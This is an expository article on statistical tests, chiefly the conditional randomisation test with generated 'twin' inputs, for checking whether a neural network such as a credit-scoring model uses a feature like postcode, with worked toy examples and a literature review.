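# Testing whether a neural network uses an input feature by comparing real inputs with conditionally generated twins

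## The question, and the ideas needed to ask it

A neural network takes in many features at once, and it is often hard to tell which of them affect its output. One statistical way to find out is to compare real inputs with synthetic twins. A statistician makes a twin by replacing one feature of a real input with a value drawn at random from those that occur alongside the remaining features, then runs the network on both versions and compares the outputs. The idea comes from the conditional randomisation test, which checks whether a variable carries information about an outcome that other variables do not. Applying it to a network changes the question to whether the network uses the variable, and the answer then depends heavily on where the replacement values come from.

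Lenders now commonly use machine-learning models in decisions about consumer credit, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. Suppose a network scores loan applications using income, postcode and a few other details, and an auditor wants to know whether postcode affects the score. Postcode is a feature, meaning a part of the input whose influence someone wants to test. In other settings, the feature might be a word or a patch of an image. Postcode's influence is hard to test because people with high incomes tend to live in certain postcodes, so the two features carry some of the same information.

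Whether a network uses an input can matter legally. Germany's former rule on scoring, available in English in activeMind.legal's *Protection of commercial transactions in the case of scoring and credit reports*, let lenders use address data as long as the score also used other data. The new § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act came into force on 20 November 2026, and according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), credit scores may no longer include address data at all. The industry association Bitkom (2026) had asked for the word "exclusively" in the draft, which would have kept the looser rule. According to *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a decision of the German data protection authorities published by the Datenschutzkonferenz, the section applies directly only to automated decisions. A ban on an input is fairly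 easy to enforce, since an inspector can ask for the list of inputs. Under a looser rule, the inspector may want to know whether an input the network receives affects the score, which the list doesn't show.

### Why the obvious tests mislead

The quickest check is to correlate past applicants' scores with some measure of their postcodes, such as average house price. But even if the network used only income, applicants from expensive postcodes would still get higher scores, because they earn more.

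More elaborate methods can go wrong in the same way. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The inputs were age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then explained the predictions with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a total among its contributors. When they used the version that accounts for correlations between features, body mass index received some of the credit even though the model did not use it. This happens because the calculation includes cases where only some features are known, and when body mass index is known but waist circumference is not, body mass index changes the best guess about waist circumference.

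In a second check, the auditor gives each applicant the postcode of another applicant picked at random, leaves everything else unchanged, and records how much the network's error rises. Statisticians call this rise permutation importance. Shuffling the postcodes breaks their link with income, as intended, but it also creates unrealistic applicants. If the application form also records the town, some applicants will now have a postcode in a different town. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, describe a medical model with pregnancy and gender among its inputs, where shuffling pregnancy means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the further examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were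 born.

Such inputs look absurd and also distort the results. Hooker and Mentch generated data from a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so they knew how much each feature should count. The first five features had equal weights. When all ten were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for linear regressions, random forests and small neural networks. Then they made the first two features strongly correlated without changing the weights. For the forests and neural networks, shuffling now ranked those two above the other three of equal weight, and often above a feature whose weight was a fifth larger. The ranking for linear regressions stayed correct. Hooker and Mentch attribute the error to extrapolation, because shuffling creates combinations of the correlated features with no training data nearby, where a flexible model's output can be almost anything.

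They judged the inflated ranking against the formula that generated the data, though. The ranking is less clearly wrong as a description of the trained networks, because their outputs did change at the shuffled points, even if training had given the networks no information about what to output there.

One remedy Hooker and Mentch recommend is to remove the feature and retrain the network. Every input is then realistic, but the retrained network is a different one and may rely on different features. Suppose a lender's original network depends heavily on postcode, but a replacement trained without postcode predicts equally well from income. An auditor who saw no loss of accuracy would wrongly conclude that the original doesn't use postcode.

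*Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) criticizes popular importance scores for mixing up marginal and conditional relevance. Marginal relevance is the information a feature provides on its own, and conditional relevance is what it adds once the other features are known. The auditor's question is about conditional relevance.

### Twins, and the vocabulary of testing

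The auditor needs a changed postcode that could still belong to the same applicant. Among applicants with the same income, town and other features, some postcodes are common, some are rare and some never occur. This pattern is the conditional distribution of postcode, which is its distribution given the values of all the other features. A twin is a copy of a real input with one feature redrawn from such a distribution, and the generator is whatever supplies the new value. The twin is exact if the generator draws from the true conditional distribution. In practice, someone usually has to estimate that distribution from data, and the estimate may be poor.

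The name "digital twin" in this sense comes from Bates, Sesia and colleagues (2020), who compared real children with synthetic offspring of the same parents in *Causal Inference in Genetic Trio Studies*. Engineers use the term for a virtual model of a physical system, such as an aircraft, an organ or a patient, that is kept up to date with data from the system and informs decisions about it (National Academies, *The Digital Twin Landscape*, 2024). An applicant's twin is one made-up row of data with no such connection to the applicant.

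After training, a network is a fixed function of its input, so the same application always produces the same score. The auditor can run the network on any application, real or invented, as often as needed. (For a chatbot whose words are chosen partly at random, the output can be the probabilities used to choose them.) All the randomness in a comparison with twins therefore comes from which applicants are in the sample and which postcodes the generator draws.

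Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not change the distribution of the other. For example, postcode and repayment are conditionally independent given income if people with the same income are equally likely to repay whatever their postcode. This is written X ⊥ Y | Z, where X is postcode, Y is repayment and Z is income. It can be true even if postcode and repayment are strongly correlated across the whole population.

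A null hypothesis is a statement of no effect that the data may give grounds to reject. To test one, the auditor computes a statistic from the data, a single number that tends to be large when there is an effect. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 means that, with no effect, a statistic this large would occur in 1% of repetitions. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which would depend on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand.

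An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis whenever a valid p-value is 0.05 or less will reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. How often this happens is the false positive rate. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) describes how false positives could mislead an oncologist who receives a treatment recommendation from a network, with a list of the genes that supposedly explain it. Because the activity of different genes is highly correlated, a careless method may list genes that the network does not use, and the oncologist may come to trust the recommendation because of them.

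A test's power is the probability that it rejects a null hypothesis that is false. A test that never rejects has a false positive rate of zero but also has no power. A large p-value is weak evidence that a feature has no influence, since the test may have had low power because the sample was too small or the statistic was insensitive to the kind of influence the feature has.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. A pregnant man is outside the support of medical records, and an applicant with a Hamburg postcode and a Munich town is outside the support of honest loan applications. Burns and colleagues want replacement values to stay inside the support because a network has trained only on inputs from there, and its behaviour on other inputs can be misleading. Exact twins always stay inside, but approximate ones may not. Borgonovo and colleagues illustrate this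 with two features whose correlation is 0.95. Plain shuffling scatters many points far from the real data. Predicting the first feature from the second and shuffling only the prediction errors puts the new points much closer, but some still fall outside the support.

### Three toy networks

We can work through a case with two features by hand. Let x1 measure how prosperous an applicant's postcode is and x2 the applicant's income. Suppose the two are jointly normal with correlation 0.8, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two such variables with correlation r, the distribution of x1 given x2 is also normal, with mean r times x2 and variance 1 − r². Here the mean is 0.8 times x2 and the variance is 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6.

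So an applicant whose income is one standard deviation above average most likely lives in a postcode about 0.8 above average, and in roughly 95% of such cases the postcode lies between −0.4 and 2.0. To make an exact twin, the statistician keeps x2, draws a fresh standard normal number z, and sets

x1′ = 0.8 · x2 + 0.6 · z.

The old value of x1 plays no part in the formula. The twin depends on the real applicant only through income.

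Three networks take these two features as input:

- Network A outputs x2.
- Network B outputs x1.
- Network C outputs x2, plus 5 if x1 and x2 differ by more than 3.

Network A scores applicants by income alone, and network B scores them by postcode alone. Network C gives most applicants the same score as A, but adds a large bonus when postcode and income are severely mismatched, as for a very poor applicant in a very rich district. Because a normal distribution can produce any number, such applicants are within the support, but they are very rare. Whether C "uses" postcode therefore depends on how the word is defined.

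### Does it matter in the world, or does the network use it?

The auditor may be asking either of two questions. The first is about borrowers, and asks whether postcode helps to predict who repays once income and the other features are known. Answering it requires records of who repaid. The second is whether this particular network's score would change if the postcode changed, which can be answered with only applications and the means to run the network on them.

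Either answer can be yes while the other is no. Postcode might carry information about repayment while the lender runs network A, which doesn't use it. Or postcode might add no information beyond income, and a network like B might still use it to score people, because the two features were so closely related in the training data that either would work for prediction.

A network that does not receive postcode cannot use it in the sense meant here, but it may still favour the residents of some postcodes through features that are correlated with address. Redrawing the postcode would not reveal this favouritism, because the input contains no postcode. Coots and colleagues raise the same concern about race and gender, which US lenders leave out of their models to comply with fair lending law.

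Much of the statistical literature is about the world, even when its methods use a neural network. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026), for instance, treats black-box predictors as surrogates for the distribution that generated the data. The network is then a tool, and its quirks are not of interest in themselves.

Chen and colleagues call the two aims being "true to the data" and being "true to the model", and they ran an experiment on each. In the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by two versions of Shapley values, and then set the top-ranked features to their average values one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster under the version that breaks the correlations between features, because the other version gave credit to features that were only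 correlated with the ones the model used. In the second, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that preserves correlations recovered more of the 40. The trained model used only a few genes from each correlated group, so Shapley values that were faithful to the model missed genes that did affect the response.

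## The conditional randomisation test and why its p-value is exact

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the conditional randomisation test (CRT) to find which of many variables carry information about an outcome. In the lending example, the test addresses the question about borrowers. Its null hypothesis is X ⊥ Y | Z, where Z now stands for all the features other than postcode. We call this the label null because it concerns the true outcome, which machine-learning researchers call the label.

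An auditor with the records of past borrowers would run the test like this:

1. Choose a statistic T that tends to be large when postcode and repayment are related in a way that the other features do not explain. Candès and colleagues used the size of the coefficient that the feature receives in a lasso, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.
2. Compute T on the real records.
3. Leave every borrower's repayment record and other features alone, and redraw each postcode from its conditional distribution given that borrower's other features. The draw must ignore both the real postcode and the repayment record. Every borrower now has a twin.
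4. Compute T on the twins in exactly the same way, refitting any model that T involves.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are K sets of twins.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of sets of twins whose T is at least as large as the real T) / (K + 1).

Suppose the auditor makes 99 sets of twins and three of them give a T at least as large as the real one. Then p = (1 + 3) / 100 = 0.04, and the auditor rejects the label null at the 5% level. With five such sets, p would be 0.06.

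The added 1 counts the real records as one of the datasets in the ranking. Without it, an auditor with 19 sets of twins would report p = 0 whenever the real T was the largest, which would happen by chance once in 20 times. With it, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (K + 1), so 19 is the fewest sets that can reach 0.05, and only if the real T is larger than the T from every set. Using more sets makes the result depend less on which twins happen to be drawn.

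### Why the p-value is exact

If the label null is true and the twins are exact, the probability of a p-value of α or less is at most α, for every α between 0 and 1. This holds for any number of records and features. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2019) give a short argument for this in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, based on exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

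1. Fix the repayment records and the other features at their observed values. The only thing still random is the column of postcodes.
2. If the label null is true, knowing who repaid reveals nothing more about the postcodes. The real column therefore follows the conditional distribution of postcode given the other features. *This step uses the label null.*
3. Each redrawn column follows the same distribution, because the generator draws from it. *This step uses the exact conditional distribution.*
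4. The real column and the K redrawn ones are therefore K + 1 independent draws from one distribution, which makes them exchangeable.
5. Computing T on each column, with the same repayment records and other features, gives K + 1 exchangeable numbers.
6. If there are no ties, the real T is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With K = 99, the p-value is 0.05 or less only if the real T is among the top five of 100, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only raise the p-value.

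The argument works for any fixed values in step 1, so it also works on average over all of them.

Many standard p-values are approximations that improve as the data grow, and they can be poor. Candès and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets with 500 records and 200 features, and applied the usual test from logistic regression to a feature with no effect. The p-value was below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of the datasets, depending on the setting. Increasing the number of records tenfold did not help when the number of features also increased tenfold.

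The CRT can give a small p-value because the label null is false, so step 2 fails, or because the generator is wrong, so step 3 fails. Either failure can make the real column stand out, and you can't tell from the p-value alone which one did. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a known bound on how much a generator's errors can raise the false positive rate.

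We can also see from the proof why plain shuffling fails as a test of the label null. Berrett and colleagues point out that if income affects repayment and varies by postcode, the real postcodes will be correlated with repayment and the shuffled ones will not, even when postcode adds no information about repayment once income is known. Shuffling only among people whose other features are identical would solve this, but with many features almost everyone is unique. Shuffling within income bands solves it only partly, because incomes still vary within a band. Berrett and colleagues instead shuffle the real values with unequal probabilities, so that arrangements are more likely if they fit the conditional distribution better. This conditional permutation test is exact under the same assumptions as the CRT.

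### A bad model costs power

The proof doesn't require T to be a good statistic. T could come from a badly trained network or a completely wrong theory of repayment, and the false positive rate would still be at most 5%. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues remark in *The Holdout Randomization Test* (2018) that even an adversary could choose the model.

Berrett and colleagues require the analyst to choose T without looking at the real values of the tested feature. An auditor who tries ten statistics on the real postcodes and reports the one with the smallest p-value has treated the real column differently from the redrawn ones, so the columns are no longer exchangeable. T may still involve fitting a model to the postcodes, as the lasso does, if the auditor repeats the fit for every redrawn column.

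A bad model reduces the test's power. In the extreme case, T comes from a model that ignores postcode, so T is the same for the real records and every set of twins. These ties give p = 1.

For less extreme cases, Katsevich and Ramdas (2020), in *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X*, worked out the cost. They suppose that the outcome is the sum of three parts:

- β times the part of X that Z does not predict
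- some function g of Z
- random noise with variance σ²

The analyst estimates g with a machine-learning model trained on separate data and subtracts the estimate from the outcome. T measures how strongly the remainder varies together with the unpredicted part of X. In large samples with small effects, power depends on the size of

β · s · √n / √(σ² + E²),

where n is the number of records, s is the standard deviation of X once Z is known, and E² is the model's mean squared error in estimating g. The error simply adds to the noise. If E² is as large as σ², the auditor needs twice as many records for the same power. But as long as β is not zero, power still approaches 100% as the records accumulate, however poor the model is.

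The formula also shows that correlation between features increases the number of records needed. In the example with two features, postcode has a standard deviation of 1 overall but only 0.6 given income. To detect the same β, the auditor needs about 2.8 times (1 / 0.36) as many records as if postcode and income were unrelated.

Katsevich and Ramdas also proved that the most powerful statistic against any particular alternative to the label null is the likelihood, which is the probability that the alternative gives to the observed outcomes, given all the features. Computing it requires knowing how the outcome depends on the features, so analysts use a learned model instead. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) also recommends this, since errors in the learned model only lower power. Analysts usually train the model to predict as accurately as possible. Shaer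 and Romano (2022), in *Learning to Increase the Power of Conditional Randomization Tests*, instead add a term to the training objective that rewards a large test statistic, because accurate prediction is only a means to a powerful test.

### Why the test needs an assumption

Most regression methods assume a particular form for how the outcome depends on the features, such as a straight line with normally distributed noise, and assume little about the features themselves. Candès and colleagues instead assume that the distribution of the features is known and allow the outcome to depend on them in any way. They call this approach "model-X", since X stands for the features, and say that it will not always be appropriate.

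The assumption is safest when the investigator controls the feature, as in a randomised clinical trial, where the researchers know each patient's probability of receiving the treatment because they set it. It is also reasonable when data on the features are plentiful but outcomes are scarce. Berrett and colleagues give the example of genetics, where many people's genomes are on record but their disease status often is not. Similarly, a lender can use loans that are still running to learn which postcodes go with which incomes, even though nobody knows yet who will repay.

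Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that a useful conditional independence test for continuous data must assume something about the joint distribution. If a test's false positive rate is at most α for every continuous joint distribution in which X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, then its power is also at most α, against every alternative and at every sample size. At the 5% level, such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

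The proof encodes one variable in another. Suppose postcode affects repayment among people with the same income, and some test usually detects this. Now suppose we change each person's income by a tiny amount, so that its distant decimal places encode their postcode. An income of 41,250 might become 41,250.000000073, where 73 is the code for the postcode. The data have barely changed, so the test should still usually reject the label null. But the label null is now true, because anyone who knows the new income to enough decimal places also knows the postcode, so the postcode adds no information about repayment. The test therefore usually rejects a true null. In the full proof, Shah and Peters use binary digits, add a little noise to keep the distribution continuous, and deal with tests that are sensitive to tiny changes.

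The theorem allows an analyst to rule out a population like this, but doing so is an assumption, and the analyst has to make some assumption of this kind. Knowing the conditional distribution of postcode given income is enough. If people with the same income are known to live in many different postcodes, income cannot reveal the postcode. Testing ordinary independence, with no third variable, avoids this problem because shuffling one variable gives a valid test. Conditional testing also avoids it when Z takes only a few values, because the analyst can test separately within each value of Z.

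As an alternative to model-X, Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z, then checking whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The analyst does not need to know any distribution, but both predictions must become accurate quickly enough as the data grow. The test also misses relationships that leave the errors uncorrelated on average. Katsevich and Ramdas found that, for a statistic of this type, knowing the mean and variance of X given Z, rather than its full distribution, is enough to control the false positive rate in large samples.

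### The holdout randomisation test

Refitting a model for every set of twins is slow, and for a large neural network it is out of the question. Tansey and colleagues avoid it by training only once:

1. Split the records into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train any predictive model on the training set, then leave it unchanged.
3. Compute the model's average error on the held-out records.
4. Redraw the tested feature in the held-out records K times, each time running the same model and computing its average error.
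5. Set p = (1 + number of redraws with an error no larger than the real one) / (K + 1).

This is a CRT in which a low prediction error takes the place of a large T, so the same proof applies. The split matters because a network may have memorised which borrowers in its training data repaid. It would then predict better from their real postcodes than from redrawn ones even if the label null were true. An auditor who receives a finished network therefore needs records that were not used to train it.

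The test runs a network on twins, but it tests the label null. If repayment depends only on income, the test will reject at most 5% of the time, even for network B, which uses only postcode. Tansey and colleagues note that a correct explanation of such a model would still list the feature as important. Testing whether the network uses a feature requires a different comparison, such as one that replaces the repayment record with the network's own output.

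The method was tested on 100 simulated datasets, each with 500 records and 500 features. Every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, and only 40 features affected the outcome. The target was for at most 10% of reported features to be false discoveries. With plain shuffling in place of conditional redraws, nearly 80% were false. Redrawing from an estimated conditional distribution made this proportion much lower, but it was still above 10%. Correcting for uncertainty in the estimate brought it close to 10% with little loss of power.

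Models that predicted better generally found more of the 40 features. Random forests did worse than their accuracy would suggest. Tansey and colleagues say this is probably because a forest's output changes only when a feature crosses one of the forest's thresholds, so a redrawn value close to the original often leaves the output unchanged.

Tansey and colleagues also reanalysed a study of how cancer cells respond to a drug, which had ranked genetic features by the size of their coefficients in a linear model. They repeated the ranking, and the test gave the fourth feature a p-value of 0.997. The test also selected 33 features from outside the top ten, including one ranked 672nd. Nobody knows which of these features matter, so the example shows that the two methods disagree but not which is right. This analysis and the comparison of models used a cross-validated version of the test, in which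 every record is held out once. This version performed well in simulations, but they had no proof that its p-values are valid.

Splitting the data reduces the test's power, since only the held-out records contribute to it. Liu, Katsevich and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation*, avoid the split. They fit one large model that predicts the outcome from all the features except the tested one, then relate whatever it leaves unexplained to the tested feature. Because the large model doesn't use the tested feature, it stays the same for every set of twins, and only the small second calculation needs repeating. In their simulations, the holdout test's power was up to about 50 percentage points lower than their method's. On data from 1,396 breast cancer cases and 164 genes, the original CRT took more than seven hours, the holdout test three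 minutes and their method less than one.

This method is less useful to an auditor with a finished network because it requires training a new model without the tested feature. The holdout test can use the network as it is.

### Testing many features

An auditor who tests 1,000 irrelevant features at the 5% level can expect about 50 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5% but makes real effects hard to detect. A common alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported features that are false positives.

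The usual way to do this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with q · i / m, where q is the false discovery rate they will accept. They then find the last p-value that does not exceed its cutoff, and report its feature and all those before it.

For example, suppose ten features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025 and 0.045, followed by six above 0.2. With q = 10%, the cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on up to 0.10. The third p-value is below its cutoff and all the later ones are above theirs, so the auditor reports three features. Testing each feature separately at the 5% level would have added the fourth.

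Combining this with the CRT takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 features and q = 10%, the first cutoff is 0.0001. A p-value that small needs at least 9,999 sets of twins per feature, so testing every feature requires computing about ten million statistics.

The guarantee is also weaker than for a single test. Benjamini–Hochberg provably controls the false discovery rate when the p-values are independent or dependent in certain favourable ways. CRT p-values may meet neither condition, though Liu and colleagues found that the procedure still worked well in their simulations. Candès and colleagues warn more generally that when tests are correlated, an analysis may usually report nothing and occasionally report a long list that is mostly wrong, even if the average share of false discoveries is acceptable.

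Candès and colleagues therefore preferred another method, model-X knockoffs, for large problems. The analyst makes one synthetic copy of every feature, without looking at the outcome, and trains a single model on the originals and copies together. For each feature, W is the importance of the original minus the importance of its copy. If the feature is irrelevant, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance.

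In the version that strictly controls the false discovery rate, the analyst finds the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and reports the features with W ≥ t. If 30 features lie above t and two lie below −t, the ratio is 3 / 30, which just meets a target of 10%.

Redrawing each feature separately does not produce knockoffs. Swapping any of the features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged, so the copies must have the same joint distribution as the originals. In the example with two features, postcode and income have a correlation of 0.8. If a statistician redraws postcode given the real income, and separately redraws income given the real postcode, the two new values have a correlation of only about 0.51.

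Knockoffs are much faster than the CRT. In a simulation with 400 records and 600 features, Candès and colleagues found that the CRT with Benjamini–Hochberg had somewhat more power than knockoffs, but it would have taken about three years on a single processor, compared with six hours for knockoffs. They then applied knockoffs to 377,749 genetic variants from 4,913 people, some of whom had Crohn's disease. Using an estimated distribution of the variants, they made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the same data.

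The CRT can also do better than knockoffs. In simulations by Tansey and colleagues, their test found 45% of the relevant features with a lasso model, while lasso knockoffs found 15%. A follow-up experiment suggested that most of the gap came from measuring importance by coefficients instead of held-out error. Knockoffs can also be erratic when few features matter. Because of the 1 in the formula, the method reports either at least ten features or none at a target of 10%. Liu and colleagues ran knockoffs on the breast cancer data 300 times with different random copies. About 45% of the runs reported nothing, and the rest reported ten or more genes. Their own method reported exactly five genes in more than 80% of runs.

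A more basic difficulty for an auditor is that the model must take the copies as inputs during training. A lender's finished network has no inputs for them, so the auditor would have to test a retrained network instead.

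## Which null hypothesis the comparison tests

An auditor who compares a network's outputs on real applications and on their twins could be testing any of three null hypotheses. As before, X is the tested feature, Z is all the other features and Y is the true outcome. The network's output is f(X, Z).

- The label null is the CRT's original hypothesis, Y ⊥ X | Z.
- The function null is f(x, z) = f(x′, z) for every z and every two values x and x′, including combinations that no applicant could have.
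- The on-support null is the same equation restricted to values that occur together in the data. Applicants with the same other features get the same output whichever of their possible postcodes they have.

The last definition must be refined for continuous features, because any single value has probability zero. *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) gives a precise version. A function does not depend on a feature if, after discarding some set of inputs with probability zero, any two remaining inputs that differ only in that feature give the same output. Equivalently, f(X, Z) = g(Z) with probability 1 for some function g of the other features Z.

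The label null does not involve the network. Whether the lender runs network A, B or C, the label null is true if repayment depends only on income and false if postcode adds information. The other two hypotheses are about the network. Both are true for network A, which outputs income, and false for network B, which outputs postcode.

Network C, which adds a bonus of 5 when postcode and income differ by more than 3, violates the function null. It also violates the on-support null, but barely, because only about two applicants per million have such a mismatch. In a population where postcode and income never differed by more than 3, C would give every possible applicant the same score as A, so it would satisfy the on-support null.

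| Network and population | Function null | On-support null |
|---|---|---|
| A | true | true |
| B | false | false |
| C, normal population | false | false |
| C, no mismatch above 3 | false | true |

The last two rows describe the same network. The function null depends only on the network, but the on-support null also depends on the population, so two auditors who test the on-support null on different applicant populations can reach different verdicts and both be correct.

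*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. Let x2 be an exact copy of x1, let the outcome be unrelated to both, and let the model output x1 − x2. The output is always 0 on real data, so the on-support null is true, but the function null is false. Shuffling x1 raises the model's mean squared error from 1 to 3. An exact twin leaves it at 1, because x2 determines x1 and the twin is therefore identical to the real input. Something similar can happen in training. In one of the paper's simulations, a linear model learned the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2 for two nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome.

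Explanation methods that vary inputs independently in effect look for violations of the function null, and may find some that could never appear in the data. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) searched for the causes of networks' predictions, using a causal model to represent the dependencies among inputs. In their case study, ignoring these dependencies produced a longer list of causes, 14.9% of which were spurious according to the causal model.

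*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three targets for a study of feature importance: one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the process that generated the data. The function and on-support nulls are about the fitted model, and the label null is about the data. Studying the learning algorithm usually means retraining the model on many samples, which someone auditing one lender's network doesn't need to do.

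The label null and the on-support null coincide in the ideal case where the network's output is exactly the probability that an applicant with those features repays. The output then varies with postcode among otherwise identical applicants if and only if their chance of repaying does. Ewald and colleagues prove a version of this for models with the lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Real networks fall short of that ideal, and with other losses even the best possible model may not use an informative feature. In another of their examples, a feature affects only how widely the outcome varies around its average. The model with the smallest squared error predicts the average, so it doesn't use the feature even though the label null is false.

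### For a deterministic network, independence means no change

To apply the CRT to the network, an auditor can replace the repayment record with the network's output Ŷ = f(X, Z). The null hypothesis becomes Ŷ ⊥ X | Z. For a deterministic network, this is the same as the on-support null.

In one direction, the on-support null implies that Ŷ = g(Z). The output is then constant given Z, so it is conditionally independent of every variable.

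The other direction takes a few steps:

1. Suppose Ŷ ⊥ X | Z, and fix the other features at some value z.
2. The output is now f(X, z), so X determines it completely.
3. Anything that is independent of X is also independent of whatever X determines. The output is therefore independent of itself.
4. Take any threshold t and let q be the probability that Ŷ ≤ t. The probability that Ŷ ≤ t and Ŷ ≤ t is obviously still q, but independence makes it q · q. So q = q², which means that q is 0 or 1.
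5. As t rises, q must jump from 0 to 1 at a single value, and the output always takes that value. This holds for every z outside a set of probability zero, which is the on-support null.

Repayment can depend slightly on postcode, because it also varies for other reasons among applicants with identical features. But once the other features are fixed, a deterministic output is either constant or varies only because of X.

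Teneggi and Sulam (2024) point out in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* that a linear model's output is conditionally independent of a feature exactly when the feature's coefficient is zero. The model x1 − x2 with identical features is an exception, because x2 determines x1, which makes the output conditionally independent of x1 even though its coefficient is 1.

The proof requires that X and Z together determine the output, which is not true in every application. Teneggi and Sulam test about 20 concepts, such as "tail" or "paws", that summarise an image without determining the network's output. The output still varies when all the concepts are fixed, so it can be independent of one concept without being constant. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) instead let the output vary by fixing only some of the features and redrawing the rest. They note that when every feature keeps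 its observed value, the output is a single number.

### Why exact twins defeat an unpaired comparison

The auditor now needs a statistic. An obvious choice is to collect the network's outputs on all the real applications and on all the twins, and test whether the two collections have different distributions. With exact twins this unpaired comparison cannot work, for the following reason:

1. A twin keeps Z and takes its new value X′ from the conditional distribution of X given Z. The pair (X′, Z) therefore has the same joint distribution as (X, Z).
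2. The network is a fixed function, and a fixed function gives equally distributed outputs on equally distributed inputs. So f(X′, Z) has the same distribution as f(X, Z).
3. An unpaired comparison gains power only from a difference between these two distributions.
4. They do not differ, whatever the network does with the feature. The comparison has no power.

An unpaired comparison of the network's outputs on real and redrawn postcodes has no null hypothesis to test. The proof that the CRT is exact needs the label null to show that the real postcodes relate to the repayment records in the same way as the redrawn ones do. The unpaired comparison does not use the repayment records, so the real and redrawn postcodes match in distribution by construction.

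As in the holdout test, the network must not have trained on the real applications, because memorised inputs could stand out from their twins.

An unpaired comparison would miss network B's use of x1. The network's output on a real applicant is x1, which is standard normal. Its output on the twin is 0.8 · x2 + 0.6 · z, where z is a fresh standard normal draw. This has mean 0 and variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so it is also standard normal. Histograms of the two sets of outputs would look the same however many applicants the auditor added.

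Yet almost every individual score changes. The real postcode, like its twin, is 0.8 · x2 plus 0.6 times a standard normal number, so subtracting the twin's output cancels the income term and leaves 0.6 times the difference between two independent standard normal numbers. The result has a standard deviation of 0.6 · √2, or about 0.85. The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so replacing the postcode changes a score by about 0.68 on average, or roughly two thirds of the score's standard deviation.

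If the auditor takes the real inputs and the twins from different applicants, an ordinary two-sample test at the 5% level rejects about 5% of the time for network B, just as it does for network A. If the auditor uses the same applicants for both, B's outputs on an applicant and on the twin have a correlation of 0.64, because the twin has the applicant's income. A test that compares the two means as if the samples were unrelated then overestimates the random variation in their difference, and it rejects only about once in 1,000 samples.

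*Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) contains a simpler example, with two inputs and two possible answers. The model always gives the first answer on the first input and the second answer on the second input. Altering the inputs reverses every answer, but the pooled answers are split evenly both before and after.

### When an unpaired difference does appear

If the generator changed nothing except the postcode, a genuine difference between the two score distributions still disproves the function null. Under that null, every twin would get exactly the same score as its original, so the distributions would match no matter which postcodes the generator supplied.

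But the difference can arise only if the generator is wrong. Suppose its postcodes are too high by 0.3 on average. Network B's outputs on the twins then have a mean of 0.3 instead of 0, and the auditor will detect the difference with a large enough sample. The auditor would correctly conclude that B uses postcode, but only because the generator is faulty. Halving the generator's error would halve the difference, and the auditor would need about four times as many applicants to detect it.

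Some faults in generating the twins don't help. Plain shuffling, for example, does not condition on income at all, but it preserves the overall distribution of postcodes, so network B's outputs on shuffled applications are still standard normal.

An unpaired difference doesn't disprove the on-support null either, because a faulty generator may produce applicants who could not exist. In the population without large mismatches, network C would react only to those applicants.

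### Anchoring the comparison on the true outcome

With exact twins, the comparison has power only if it uses something tied to the real postcode and not to the redrawn one. It can use the true outcome, as the holdout randomisation test does.

The comparison then tests the label null, whatever the network does with the feature. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) makes the same point about importance scores. If a feature is conditionally independent of the outcome, its conditional importance is zero, but its permutation importance may not be.

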